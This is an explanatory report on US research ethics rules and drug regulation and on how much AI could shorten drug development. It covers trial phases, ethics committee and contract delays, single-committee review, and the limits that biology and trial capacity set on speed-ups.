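# Research ethics rules and the pace of AI-driven medical progress

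## What the rules on human research require

Research ethics rules are the laws, regulations and professional codes that govern experiments on people. New medicines are also subject to drug regulation, the body of law that determines which products companies may sell. Together, these rules set most of the steps a drug goes through between the laboratory and the pharmacy. Forecasts of fast medical progress through artificial intelligence, such as that of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, depend partly on how quickly a drug can complete those steps.

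In the United States, nobody can give a drug designed by an AI system to a volunteer until an ethics committee has approved the study and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal medicines regulator, has had the chance to object. Nobody can sell the drug until the FDA has approved it. Under the federal regulation on investigational drugs in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), the amount of information the FDA wants before a human study depends on factors such as the drug's novelty, its known or suspected risks and the stage of testing. The method of discovery is not among the factors named there, so an AI-designed drug starts under the same rules as any other.

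### From the laboratory to the patient

A trial's sponsor, the company or institution responsible for it, first tests the drug in cells and animals. Researchers learn how an animal's body absorbs and breaks down the drug, which doses are harmful, and which organs are damaged. Depending on the drug and the stage, they also test for effects on reproduction and the developing fetus. The regulation refers to studies "involving laboratory animals or in vitro" (in cells or tissue outside a living body), which leaves some room for methods other than animal testing. In practice, sponsors of small-molecule drugs have usually submitted toxicology data from two animal species, according to HHS's *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), a plan by the US health department to speed up early trials. Developing one antibody drug may take hundreds of animals.

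The sponsor then files an investigational new drug application (IND), which lets it test an unapproved drug on people. The IND contains the animal and laboratory results, how the sponsor makes the drug and checks its purity, a written plan (the protocol) for each study, any information from earlier human use, and a commitment that an ethics committee will review every study. If the FDA raises no objection within 30 days, the IND takes effect without a letter of permission.

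The FDA can stop a trial only by ordering a clinical hold, and the eCFR limits the grounds for one. For a first study, these include an "unreasonable and significant risk" to participants, unqualified investigators, and too little information for reviewers to judge the risk. In later phases, the FDA may also halt a study whose design clearly cannot meet its objectives. Holds are rare, according to *Step 3*, the FDA's public guide to clinical research. Reviewers more often send comments, which a sponsor may disregard unless they accompany a hold.

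An ethics committee, in the US an institutional review board (IRB), is the body that must approve a study on people before it starts. Under the eCFR's *IRB Functions and Operations*, it may approve a plan, require changes or reject it. Approval normally takes a majority vote at a meeting where at least one member's main concerns lie outside science, though the chair or an experienced member may clear certain minimal-risk studies alone. The committee has to find that:

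- the researchers have minimized the risks, using a sound research design;
- the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to any benefit to participants and to the importance of the knowledge;
- the choice of participants is fair;
- the researchers will obtain and document consent;
- the plan provides, where appropriate, for safety monitoring and privacy.

When weighing risks, committee members should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy. A committee therefore has no mandate to refuse a trial because it dislikes what the science may lead to. Once a study is running, the committee reviews it again at least once a year.

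Ethics review and the FDA's 30-day review can overlap. When the sponsor files the IND, it only has to commit to ethics review, and for protocols added later, the regulation allows FDA submission and ethics review in either order. But some committees, as HHS notes, wait for the IND to take effect before they review the protocol, which delays the trial.

Informed consent is a participant's voluntary agreement to join a study after hearing its purpose, risks and alternatives. The eCFR's *Informed Consent of Human Subjects* requires investigators to use language the person understands, give them enough opportunity to consider whether to take part, and minimize pressure. A consent form may not make anyone sign away legal rights. A legal representative can agree for a person who cannot. The exceptions to the consent requirement are narrow. A committee may waive consent for a minimal-risk study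 that researchers could not practicably carry out otherwise. It may also allow emergency research on people who are close to death and unable to consent, provided that the communities they will come from have been consulted and other safeguards are in place. The president may waive consent for soldiers in a particular military operation.

Human testing then usually proceeds in three phases, which may overlap. The sizes and lengths below are those in FDA's guide.

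| Phase | What researchers want to learn | Participants | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How the body handles the drug, which doses it tolerates, early side effects | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months |
| 2 | First signs of benefit, common short-term side effects | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years |
| 3 | Whether the drug benefits a defined group of patients, and rarer or later side effects | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years |

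After Phase 3, the sponsor applies for permission to market the drug, and FDA reviewers judge whether the trials have shown that it is safe and effective. The FDA tells developers to provide adequate data from two large controlled trials, but under a draft guidance described in the 2026 roadmap, one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be enough for many drugs. Until approval, the sponsor may not sell the drug commercially or promote it as safe or effective. Some patients can get it earlier through expanded access, which allows treatment with an unapproved drug outside a trial. The FDA can end this access if the conditions for it are no longer met, and a sponsor that charges for the drug must show that charging will not interfere with developing it for the market.

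### Where the rules came from

*The Nuremberg Code* of 1947, the oldest of the main texts, came out of the trials of Nazi doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. It has ten points, and its opening sentence makes the voluntary consent of the subject "absolutely essential". Under several of the other points, which are still recognizable in present practice, researchers should build on animal experiments, keep the risk in proportion to the humanitarian importance of the problem, and let a participant stop. The World Medical Association (WMA), an international federation of doctors' associations, followed in 1964 with the Declaration of Helsinki, an ethical code for medical research. The latest revision (WMA, 2024) strengthened protections for vulnerable groups and commitments to transparency and fairness.

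American drug law took its present shape after thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. The drug caused more than ten thousand birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey kept it off the US market at the time by refusing the application because it lacked adequate safety data. But the manufacturer had given the drug to 1,200 American physicians, and about 20,000 patients took it in what was called a clinical trial. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* links 17 US births of deformed infants to the drug.

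Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not act within 60 days. Since 1962, manufacturers have needed the agency's approval and have had to prove through "adequate and well-controlled" studies that the drug works. The amendments also required informed consent in those studies. Although thalidomide was a failure of safety, the proof of effectiveness adds the most to development time today, because it is the main purpose of a Phase 3 trial. The bill began before the scandal with Senator Estes Kefauver's hearings on drug prices and extravagant advertising, and the FDA drafted further provisions once the birth defects became news.

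Research ethics owes much to the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which researchers watched the untreated disease run its course in poor, rural Black men. They withheld effective treatment long after it became generally available, so as not to interrupt the project. Newspapers exposed the study in 1972, and two years later the National Research Act set up a commission to state the principles for research on people. The commission's 1979 Belmont Report, reproduced in full in HHS's *Read the Belmont Report*, rests on respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Respect for persons requires informed consent, which the commission divided into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Justice requires fair selection, so that researchers do not choose people merely because they are poor, confined or easy to reach.

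Beneficence calls for weighing risks against benefits. The commission gave special weight to the person in the study, but it also wrote that beneficence requires concern about "the loss of the substantial benefits that might be gained from research." On that reading, a delay that protects nobody is an ethical harm by the rules' own standards.

Two sets of US regulations give these ideas legal force. The FDA's consent rule, *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1981), covers trials of the products the agency regulates, regardless of who funds them. The Common Rule, which 15 federal departments and agencies adopted in 1991, covers research that those agencies support. It stayed virtually unchanged until a revision in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updated Common Rule*. A federally funded drug trial can fall under both sets of regulations, but it rarely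 faces two different ethical tests, because the Common Rule's *Criteria for IRB approval of research* in the eCFR match the FDA's almost word for word on risk.

Companies that test drugs in several countries also follow an international standard for good clinical practice, ICH E6. Regulators and industry representatives write it together in the International Council for Harmonisation so that authorities in one member region can accept trials from another. The council adopted the current version, E6(R3), in January 2025, according to Sidley's *International Council Finalizes Modernized Global Good Clinical Practice Guideline* (2025). It took effect in the European Union that July. A further annex, on trials that take place partly outside the clinic or use routine health data, applies there from January 15, 2027, according to EMA's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*. The new version encourages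 sponsors to match their precautions to a trial's risk, which in principle should reduce the work that simple trials require.

### Ethics rules and drug regulation

Consent, independent review and limits on risk protect the people in a study, while proof of safety and benefit protects the much larger number who will take the drug afterwards. The difference matters when someone blames "ethics rules" for slow medical progress, because removing one kind of protection would not remove the other. A sponsor would still have to run a Phase 3 trial if Congress abolished the consent requirement. If Congress instead abolished only the requirement to prove effectiveness, any remaining trials would still need volunteers' consent and a committee's approval.

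Drug regulation also covers some activities that research ethics rules may not. The commission behind the Belmont Report distinguished research, which aims at general knowledge, from medical practice, which aims to help a particular patient. A surgeon who departs from the standard operation to help one patient is not necessarily doing research. But a company cannot market an unapproved drug by describing each sale as treatment.

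In a drug trial, ethics rules and drug regulation overlap considerably. The FDA reviews an IND in every phase for the safety and rights of participants, and from Phase 2 onwards it also reviews scientific quality. The ethics committee must protect participants too, and it has to look at research design because a trial too poorly designed to answer its question exposes people to risk for nothing. Some duplication is therefore deliberate. Because of this overlap, nobody can assign every month of delay to either "ethics" or "regulation", so it is more useful to divide delays by cause.

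### Three sources of delay, and outright bans

Procedural delay is time spent on applications, reviews, contracts and queues, during which nobody learns anything about the treatment. When a trial without federal funding runs at dozens of hospitals, each may send the same protocol to its own ethics committee. HHS sees no corresponding benefit to participants in this repetition, and estimates that ethics approval and contract negotiation can delay the first patient's enrollment by up to 13 months. Much of this delay comes from custom, since the federal regulations in the eCFR already let a hospital rely on another qualified committee's review, and no ethics rule requires a hospital and a sponsor to spend months negotiating a budget.

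An evidence requirement is what a sponsor must show a regulator before approval. One example is the expectation of two large trials. If the FDA instead accepts one trial with supporting evidence, the sponsor needs fewer patients and less money, and it also saves time if the two trials would have run one after the other. But relying on a single trial raises the chance of approving a drug on a fluke result, which is why the supporting evidence matters. Unlike time spent in a queue, time spent on a trial produces knowledge, and the argument is over how much knowledge is enough.

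Biological waiting time is the time the body or the disease needs to show an effect, regardless of the rules. A woman who took thalidomide early in pregnancy learned of the harm months later, when her child was born. A quicker committee or a more lenient regulator could not have shortened that wait. A test in a pregnant animal may show an effect sooner, but only the effect on that animal.

How long a drug trial takes often depends on both the biology of the disease and the evidence the regulator requires. If a regulator wants proof that a drug prevents fractures, the sponsor has to wait until enough participants have broken bones. The sponsor can stop earlier if the regulator accepts a change in bone density instead, but the denser bones may turn out not to be stronger.

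Some rules forbid experiments rather than delay them. *The Nuremberg Code* bars any experiment where researchers have prior reason to expect death or disabling injury, "except, perhaps," where the experimenting physicians are also subjects. The Belmont commission held that brutal or inhumane treatment is never morally justified. Neither faster paperwork nor a better drug candidate will make such experiments permissible. The Tuskegee study left men with a curable disease untreated in order to chart its course, and a similar study today would be impermissible however valuable the data. Researchers have to get that knowledge some other way or go without it, and tables of trial durations don't show this loss.

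It is not always clear which research is forbidden. The Belmont Report, for example, leaves open whether studies may put children at more than minimal risk with no immediate prospect of benefit to them. Some held that such research is inadmissible, while others replied that a ban would rule out work of great value to children in the future.

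## How long medical development takes and how far AI could shorten it

A new drug takes about 15 years to get from the start of discovery to approval, and roughly ten of those years come after the first volunteer receives a dose. AI could greatly shorten the years before that, but even if it eliminated them, patients would still wait about ten years unless trials also became faster.

### The years before and after the first dose

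In discovery, scientists look for a molecule in the body that plays a part in a disease, and for a compound that acts on it. They then test the compound in cells and animals, which is called preclinical testing. Together these steps typically take five to six years, according to *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry*, a report from ITIF, an American technology policy think tank. AI has already shortened them for some drugs. ITIF cites a Boston Consulting Group study of 15 AI-assisted drug candidates that reached human trials, five of them in under four years.

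The most recent figures for the clinical years come from IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers and sells data about them. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) gives a median of 10 years from the start of Phase 1 to approval in 2025. The median was also 10 years in 2022, then fell to 9.7 in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024, according to an IQVIA executive's article in Applied Clinical Trials, *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). IQVIA revises these figures, and *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (Roland, 2025) had earlier given 9.3 years for 2024, so a difference of a few months between two years doesn't mean much.

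Slower enrollment explains part of the latest rise. The typical trial took 16.3 months to enroll its patients in 2025, up from 14.9. Cancer trials enrolled faster, but they also made up a larger share of the trials that finished enrolling, which canceled out the gain. The gaps between trials, when sponsors decide whether to continue, find staff and money, and prepare the next study, also grew. They added 17 months to a typical program in 2024, by Roland's figures, down from a pandemic peak of 32 months in 2022. They then lengthened by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

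The phases themselves overlap. On averages from the mid-2010s, Phase 1 lasted 33 months, Phase 2 lasted 38 and Phase 3 lasted 45, which adds up to almost ten years. Yet less than seven years passed between the start of Phase 1 and the application for approval, because sponsors typically began Phase 2 only 20 months into Phase 1. (These phases are longer than the ones in the FDA's guide, probably because one phase can contain several trials.)

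Development times also differ by disease, and even more between drugs for similar diseases. *Accelerating Drug Development*, an IQVIA white paper by Smith, Hart and colleagues, covers drugs first approved between 2020 and 2024, except those for Covid-19, and counts the years from each drug's first Phase 1 trial to that approval.

| Disease area | Median (years) | Middle half of drugs (years) | Fastest tenth (years) |
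|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious diseases | 7.6 | 4.8 to 10.7 | under 4.3 |
| Cancer | 8.1 | 5.7 to 11.8 | under 4.9 |
| Immune diseases | 9.2 | 6.8 to 10.2 | under 6.2 |

The median across all areas was about 8 years, two years less than IQVIA's headline figure. Smith and colleagues measured the time until a drug's first approval anywhere in the world. IQVIA's figure describes whole development programs and can include planning and start-up time that their simpler count misses. Eight years is therefore the better guide to when a drug first reaches any market.

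Drug development has not become faster, whether it is timed to approval or to reimbursement. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) found a median of 8.3 years for drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020, with no clear trend over the decade. A study described in *Researchers find similar drug development to reimbursement timelines for major markets* (Al-Faruque, 2026) also counted the time until insurers or health systems agreed to pay. Its median for the United States rose slightly, from 9 years for 2014–2017 to 9.35 for 2021–2024.

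Regulators' review of the finished application takes up about one of the 15 years. The median review in 2024 took 356 days at the FDA, 290 in Japan and 430 at the European Medicines Agency, according to RAPS's *Japan's PMDA had shortest review times*. If the FDA approved every drug on the day the application arrived, 15 years would become 14. *Faster New Drug Approval Times Are More Than Offset by Longer Clinical* (2020), from Tufts University's research center CSDD, compared US approvals in 2014–2018 with those in 2008–2013. On average, review had become 1.9 months shorter, but the clinical phase had become 6.7 months longer.

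Outside the United States, patients may wait longer for the company to apply than for the regulator to decide. For the new drugs that Switzerland approved in 2025, companies applied there a median of 569 days after first applying elsewhere, according to Swissmedic's *CIRS study on authorisation times for human medicinal products* (2026). The regulator's procedure then took 413 days.

### A formula for the gain from AI

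Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, give a simple formula for how long a research project takes once AI speeds up part of it:

total time = (compressible time ÷ acceleration factor) + non-compressible time

Compressible time is work that software or robots could do faster, such as reading papers, analyzing data or handling samples. Non-compressible time is time spent waiting for biological processes, such as cells dividing or a tumor growing. However much the compressible work speeds up, the project cannot take less than the non-compressible time.

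Their example is a 36-month project, about the length of a PhD, with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of laboratory work. Researchers spend 3 of the laboratory months waiting for biological processes. If AI does the cognitive work 100 times faster and robots do the other 9 months of laboratory work 25 times faster, those parts take 0.24 and 0.36 months. With the 3 months of waiting, the project takes 3.6 months, a tenth of the original time, and waiting rises from 8% of the total to 83%. If AI speeds up only the cognitive work, the project takes 12.2 months.

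The factors of 100 and 25 come from a review of 16 publications that reported speed-ups, mostly for single tasks. In one of them, a robot ran 688 chemistry experiments in 8 days, about 40 times as fast as a person who needs half a day for each. Much of the gain came from handling 16 samples side by side around the clock, so a researcher who needs the result of one experiment doesn't get it 40 times sooner. For the AI of 2025, Hebenstreit and colleagues assumed a factor of only 2 for both kinds of work, which would shorten the project to 19.5 months.

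They also asked eight biomedical researchers about projects published in journals such as *Nature* and *Immunity*. The projects took 72 months on average. The researchers named running experiments, the publication process and data analysis as the slowest tasks, and put ethics approvals and permits among the least time-consuming. Seven of the eight thought a 25-fold speed-up of experiments was an overestimate. One pointed out that "the blood sampling of 200 individuals simply take[s] a definite time." All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit.

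Eight people are too few for firm conclusions. They were also describing research projects, so their low ranking of ethics approval may not apply to drug trials at dozens of hospitals.

A delay can also take up a much larger share of a project once the other steps speed up. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite average ethics approval times of 50 to 138 days, from a study in which 66 European committees reviewed the same observational protocol on brain injury. A 138-day wait is less than 4% of a ten-year clinical program. In the example of the 36-month project that AI shortens to 3.6 months, the same wait would be longer than everything else combined. The example treats ethics approval as cognitive work that AI speeds up 100 times. If committees still took 50 to 138 days and the experiments had to wait for them, the project would last roughly 5 to 8 months, and the speedup would drop from tenfold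 to between fourfold and sevenfold.

### The formula applied to a drug

The laboratory project can become ten times as fast because biology accounts for only a twelfth of its time. In a drug program, the trials alone take most of the time. ITIF puts the path from Phase 1 to approval at 10.5 years. If discovery and preclinical work take 5.5 years and AI cuts them to zero, the program shrinks from 16 years to 10.5, making it only 1.5 times as fast. The speedup is 1.55 times with IQVIA's newer figure of 10 years and 1.7 times with Smith and colleagues' figure of 8 years.

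These results assume that AI does not shorten the clinical years, which is too pessimistic because biology accounts for only part of that time. The table starts from 5.5 years before the first dose and 10 years after it, then removes one delay after another. It assumes 20 months for the gaps between trials and one year for marketing review.

| Change | Total (years) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 1 |
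| Discovery and preclinical work take half as long | 12.8 | 1.2 |
| Discovery and preclinical work take no time | 10 | 1.55 |
| Sponsors also start each trial as soon as the last one ends | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| Regulators also decide on the day of the application | 7.3 | 2.1 |

The remaining 7.3 years go to starting the trials, enrolling patients, treating them and following them up. If three trials ran in a row and each took the median 16.3 months to enroll, enrollment would take about four years, more than half of this time. The real share is probably lower, because early trials are smaller and phases overlap. Logistics and consent both slow enrollment, and AI might help with the logistics. Sponsors would also have to solve slow enrollment before a program could reach its biological minimum.

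Some drugs have come much closer to the minimum under existing rules. Amgen's lung cancer drug sotorasib went from Phase 1 to US approval in about 2.8 years. Amgen expanded its first trial directly into a larger one when early patients responded, and the FDA accepted tumor shrinkage, seen in about 36% of patients, as sufficient for approval while further trials continued. For such a drug, eliminating 5.5 years of earlier work would make the whole path three times as fast. Vertex's cystic fibrosis drug elexacaftor took 1,043 days from the start of clinical development to approval and, according to Brown and colleagues, did not use the early-approval route that sotorasib used.

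It is hard to tell from such successes what makes a program fast. Smith and colleagues list eight quick programs, seven of them for rare diseases, and count this among the reasons for the speed. But Brown and colleagues compared drugs that were developed quickly with drugs that were developed slowly, and found that US rare-disease status was associated with 1.5 additional years of development after accounting for other factors. Patients with rare diseases are hard to find, and researchers often know little about how the illness normally progresses.

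The evidence on the FDA's fast-track programs is also mixed. In the same analysis, accelerated approval, which lets the agency rely on early signs of benefit, was associated with development times about three years shorter. But in the study Al-Faruque describes, US drugs with at least one expedited pathway took 9.35 years in 2021–2024, slightly longer than the 9.22 years for standard approvals. Both findings can be right, because the second study grouped all the fast-track programs together, including some that shorten only the final review, and didn't adjust for differences between drugs.

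A company can also save time without better biology or special treatment from a regulator. Eli Lilly cut its average development time from about 10.5 years to between 8 and 8.5, according to Smith and colleagues. It reorganized its development work, simplified consent forms and shortened the handovers between stages, sometimes by more than eight months per program. AI could plausibly help other companies do the same, but industry-wide figures don't yet show this. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, sees an effect of AI on success rates at small companies, but none on overall speed.

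### Later drugs and fewer drugs

Latency is the time one treatment takes to pass from idea to approval. Throughput is the number of treatments approved per year. A delay always adds to latency but does not necessarily reduce throughput.

Suppose companies launch 80 new drugs a year, and a new rule adds a year of paperwork to every program. Launches stop for a year and then resume at 80 a year, with each drug arriving a year later than it would have. People who fall ill during the wait may die for lack of a drug that would otherwise have existed. But the yearly number of launches recovers because companies work on many drugs at the same time. They had 22,940 candidates in development at the start of 2026, according to BioSpace's *Pharma Pipeline Stalls for First Time in Decades*.

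The actual number of launches is close to the one in the example. The IQVIA Institute counted 79 launches of drugs with new active substances worldwide in 2025 and, based on drugs already in late-stage development, expects 70 to 80 a year over the next five years. A compound that an AI system invents today would have to get through development exceptionally fast to affect the number of launches in that period.

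The number of drugs that can be tested each year depends on how many trials companies can pay for and hospitals can carry out, and on how many patients take part. Suppose a country's hospitals can enroll 50,000 people a year in Phase 3 trials, and each trial needs 1,000. They can then complete 50 trials a year, whether an ethics committee takes a week or six months. If AI doubled the number of promising drug candidates, the extra ones would have to wait, and the average drug would take longer. Approvals would rise only if sponsors used AI to choose better candidates for the 50 trials, or found a way to learn as much from fewer patients.

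Trial capacity already appears tight. Sponsors started 5,318 trials in 2024, almost exactly as many as in 2019, by Roland's count. More than half of trial sites report limited capacity, according to a brief that the consultancy Bain & Company wrote with OpenAI. Both firms have an interest in selling AI as the remedy, but the sites reported the limits themselves.

Longer development times can still reduce the number of new drugs, because delay costs companies money. A company usually files its patents before trials begin, so each month of testing leaves one less month of patent-protected sales. Brown and colleagues estimate the cost of delay from the price of a voucher that entitles its owner to a faster FDA review. The voucher moves the target date forward by about 120 days, and companies have paid $100 million or more for one, or nearly $1 million a day. At that price, a long enough delay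 makes some drugs not worth developing, so they never reach patients.

### Experiments that must follow one another

Testing many drugs side by side doesn't save time when researchers need the result of one study before they can design the next. Suppose a first study in patients shows that a drug works only in people with a certain mutation. In a second study, researchers try higher doses in those people and find that the disease becomes resistant. In a third, they add another drug to prevent the resistance. If each study takes two years, the three take six years, even if an AI system analyzes each result and plans the next study in an afternoon.

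Procedural delay adds up in the same way. If approvals and contracts take six months before each study, which is about half of the 13 months HHS gives as the upper end, the sequence takes seven and a half years. Three unrelated drugs going through the same procedure at the same time would each be delayed by only six months.

Treatments for cystic fibrosis improved through such a sequence. Elexacaftor reached patients as part of Trikafta, which combines it with two earlier Vertex drugs, so the company had to develop those first. Vertex's earlier products each spent more than 2,000 days in clinical development, about twice as long as elexacaftor. Brown and colleagues attribute the difference to experience and to less uncertainty about what the regulator would require. If they are right, later steps in a sequence can go faster than earlier ones, even without AI.

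Sponsors can shorten a sequence of studies by taking risks. Some of the fast programs that Smith and colleagues studied started Phase 3 while Phase 2 was still running, which can save a year or more. If the Phase 2 results are disappointing, the company has wasted money and exposed more patients to a drug that doesn't work. Researchers can also test several doses or combinations at once instead of one after another, but they need more patients and have to guess which versions are worth testing. Better predictions from AI would make both approaches safer and might also make whole studies unnecessary, a possibility that Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left out of their estimates.

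A procedural delay slows a series of studies proportionally more when the body responds quickly, because each study is shorter. If studies take two years, researchers can run five in a row in a decade when each starts immediately, and four when each has to wait six months first, a loss of one fifth. If studies take three months, the same wait reduces the number from 40 to 13, a loss of about two thirds.

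## Ethics committee review

A hospital needs ethics approval, an agreed budget and a signed contract with the sponsor before it can enroll anyone in a drug trial. The time that ethics review adds depends on how much these tasks overlap. In the most detailed American data, ethics approval took more than four months at the typical hospital. But contracts took slightly longer and ran alongside it, so instant approval would have let only about half the hospitals open the trial earlier, by roughly a month.

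### How a review proceeds

The investigator, the doctor who leads the trial at a hospital, sends the committee the protocol, the consent form, a summary of the drug's known risks and any advertisements for volunteers. The committee's staff check that nothing is missing and decide which kind of review the study needs. Most trials of new drugs go to the full committee, because giving someone an unapproved drug rarely counts as minimal risk. Low-risk studies can get an expedited review by one member, who may ask for changes but cannot reject the study.

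At the meeting, members often ask for changes, such as a clearer description of a side effect or an extra safety test. If the changes are small and specific, the chair can check them and approve the study. If members still cannot judge the risk, the study goes back to a later meeting. If the committee meets monthly, one unanswered question can delay the study by a month. A committee that rejects a study must explain why in writing and let the investigator respond. Hospital managers cannot overrule a rejection, though they may decline to host an approved trial.

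The committee stays involved after it approves a study. Investigators need its approval for later changes to the protocol, except when they must act immediately to protect participants. HHS cites research in which 45% of protocol amendments were at least somewhat avoidable. The trial usually continues during the committee's yearly review, but the investigator has to stop enrolling participants if approval lapses. The revised Common Rule dropped the yearly review for many low-risk studies.

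During the first review, the hospital can also negotiate the contract and budget, train staff, and prepare its pharmacy and laboratories. All of this must be finished before the first participant enrolls, and sometimes before anyone can be screened, according to Boston University's *CRRO Clinical Research Seminar February 2023 Study Startup* (2023). At the institution described in *Streamlining and cycle time reduction of the startup phase of clinical trials*, the main causes of delay were irregular committee meetings and slow approval by the pharmacy and the clinical laboratory.

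### Measured review times

Goyal, Schibler and colleagues timed each step of start-up at hospitals and clinics in nine large heart-disease trials (*Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance During the Start-up*, 2021). They measured from the day a site received the final protocol. The trials began enrolling between 2004 and 2012, and the analysis of ethics approval covers 2,225 sites.

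| Step | Median, all sites (days) | Middle half of sites (days) | Median, fastest tenth (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics approval and paperwork for drug shipment | 132 | 78 to 209 | 34 |
| Signed contract | 143 | 74 to 250 | 31 |
| Permission to enroll | 171 | 114 to 246 | 56 |
| From permission to first participant | 66 | 33 to 124 | 12 |
| From protocol to first participant | 255 | 177 to 350 | 106 |

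The 132 days include time the hospital spent preparing its application and documents, so they overstate how long the committee took. A body that accredits research protection programs found that full approval by US committees took 37 days on average, according to *COVID-19 pandemic response varies by clinical trial sponsor type*. The two figures cover different institutions and periods, but much of the gap probably comes from the time before the committee receives a complete application.

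Goyal and colleagues also found that about half the sites signed the contract first, then waited a median of 30 more days for ethics approval and the related paperwork. The other sites got ethics approval first and waited a median of 46 more days for the contract. If committees had approved every trial immediately, the first group would have saved about a month and the second group would have saved no time.

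The saving would be larger where hospitals do the two tasks one after the other. Goyal and colleagues note that many do this to avoid paying for a contract for a trial that the committee may reject, or for a review of a trial whose contract may fall through. At these hospitals, every day of ethics review delays the trial's start by a day, though no ethics rule requires them to wait.

These trials are old, and the typical hospital may be faster today, but medical centers still miss their targets. HHS describes 90 days as the standard many sites aim for, and cites data in which opening a trial took well over 160 days. *Tufts CSDD-goBalto Site Selection Market Research (START II)*, by Harper, Wilkinson and colleagues (2017), is a survey of drug companies and the firms that run trials for them. Start-up took an average of 17.5 weeks at sites the company had worked with before and 22 weeks at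 new ones. The fastest third of companies needed 9 and 12 weeks, respectively. Respondents estimated these times themselves, and the survey's partner, goBalto, sold software for starting trials.

### The 13-month figure

HHS cites *Assessing Study Start-up Practices, Performance, and Perceptions Among Sponsors* (2018) for its estimate of up to 13 months' delay, but the paper doesn't obviously support the number. Its abstract gives an average of 5 to 6 months for the whole process from identifying a site to opening it.

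The number does match an older report from the same research center at Tufts University. Mathias, Lamberti and Getz (2012), in *'START' (Start-up Time And Readiness Tracking) Study*, collected company records on 105 trials at 5,296 sites, although many of the records lacked dates. At academic institutions, an average of 13.0 months passed between the sponsor's first visit and the first patient:

- 3.2 months until the sponsor sent a contract or budget;
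- 4.7 months until both sides signed;
- 2.2 months until the site was ready to start;
- 2.9 months until the first patient enrolled.

If the 13 months come from the study by Mathias and colleagues, they include the sponsor's delay in sending a contract and the search for a patient after the site had opened. The researchers did not time ethics review separately, so nobody can calculate its share from their data. Contract negotiation was the longest step, at 36% of the total.

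Most sites were also faster than the academic ones. The average in North America was 7.4 months, and group medical practices, which signed contracts in less than a month, took 7.2. For Phase 1 trials, the main focus of the HHS plan, the average was 6.5 months, but that figure comes from only about 27 sites.

Thirteen months is also near the slow end in Goyal and colleagues' data. Among sites that used their own institution's committee, a quarter took longer than 390 days, or almost 13 months, to enroll their first participant. In a trial at many hospitals, however, the first patient comes from one of the fastest sites. The median for the fastest tenth of sites was 106 days, or three and a half months. Slow hospitals delay such a trial mostly by joining late, which prolongs enrollment. In the Phase 2 and 3 trials that Mathias and colleagues studied, the second half of the sites took 8.2 months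 to open after the first half had opened. A Phase 1 trial at a single hospital has no faster site that could start first.

Contracts look like the larger problem at the slowest institutions. Applied Clinical Trials' *Survey Results of Start-Up Cycle Times* (2012), a summary of the same Tufts research, calls contract negotiation the largest bottleneck. It took an average of 4.1 months at academic centers and hospitals and 1.1 months at for-profit sites. Negotiation took even longer in a medical device trial at four US children's hospitals. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* reports an average of 41 weeks to agree on a contract and 36 to agree on a budget, partly in parallel, out of 64 weeks between the company's first contact and the first enrollment.

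The two sides disagree mainly about money and liability. In *Expert Meeting on Site Metrics for Study Start-Up*, the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, a partnership that works to improve trials, lists common points of dispute, including who pays if a participant is injured, who owns inventions, and whether researchers may publish the results. Such disputes can end a site's participation. In Harper and colleagues' survey, companies reported that about 11% of chosen sites never opened, and blamed budgets and contracts for about half of these failures. They did not list rejection by an ethics committee among the main reasons.

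Deepak Bhatt, a cardiologist who wrote a commentary on the heart trials, said in Medical Ethics Advisor's *Observational Study Highlights Differences in IRB Start-Up Times* that "the parts that really slow things down are contracting and IRB approval." Hospitals would have to speed up both to gain much, since faster ethics approval helps little while lawyers are still negotiating the contract. In the nine trials, sites waited a median of 171 days for permission to enroll. Even with instant ethics approval, most would still have needed about 143 days for the contract.

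### One review for many hospitals

Under single review, one committee approves a trial for all the hospitals taking part. That committee may belong to a university or to a company that reviews trials for a fee. Drug companies mostly use commercial committees.

Most federally funded studies with several US sites must already use a single ethics committee. The National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, has required this since January 2018, and the Common Rule since January 2020. Company-funded trials are exempt, so a hospital can insist on using its own committee.

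The FDA proposed in September 2022 to extend the requirement to the trials it regulates, but it has still not made the rule final. In June 2026, HHS wrote that the agency was "considering" such a rule. The Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that Congress created to support the FDA, lists it among the government's planned regulations for 2026. But BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) notes that making such a rule can take more than a year, and *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that agencies often miss the dates in these plans, sometimes by several years. In December 2026, CTTI's *New State Of Brief Explores the Future of IRB Review* (2026) still described the extension as a possibility.

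In Goyal and colleagues' study, sites that used a central committee had approval after a median of 78 days (the middle half took 45 to 124), compared with 165 days (112 to 244) for sites with a local committee. The time from protocol to first participant was also shorter with a central committee, at 199 days compared with 287.

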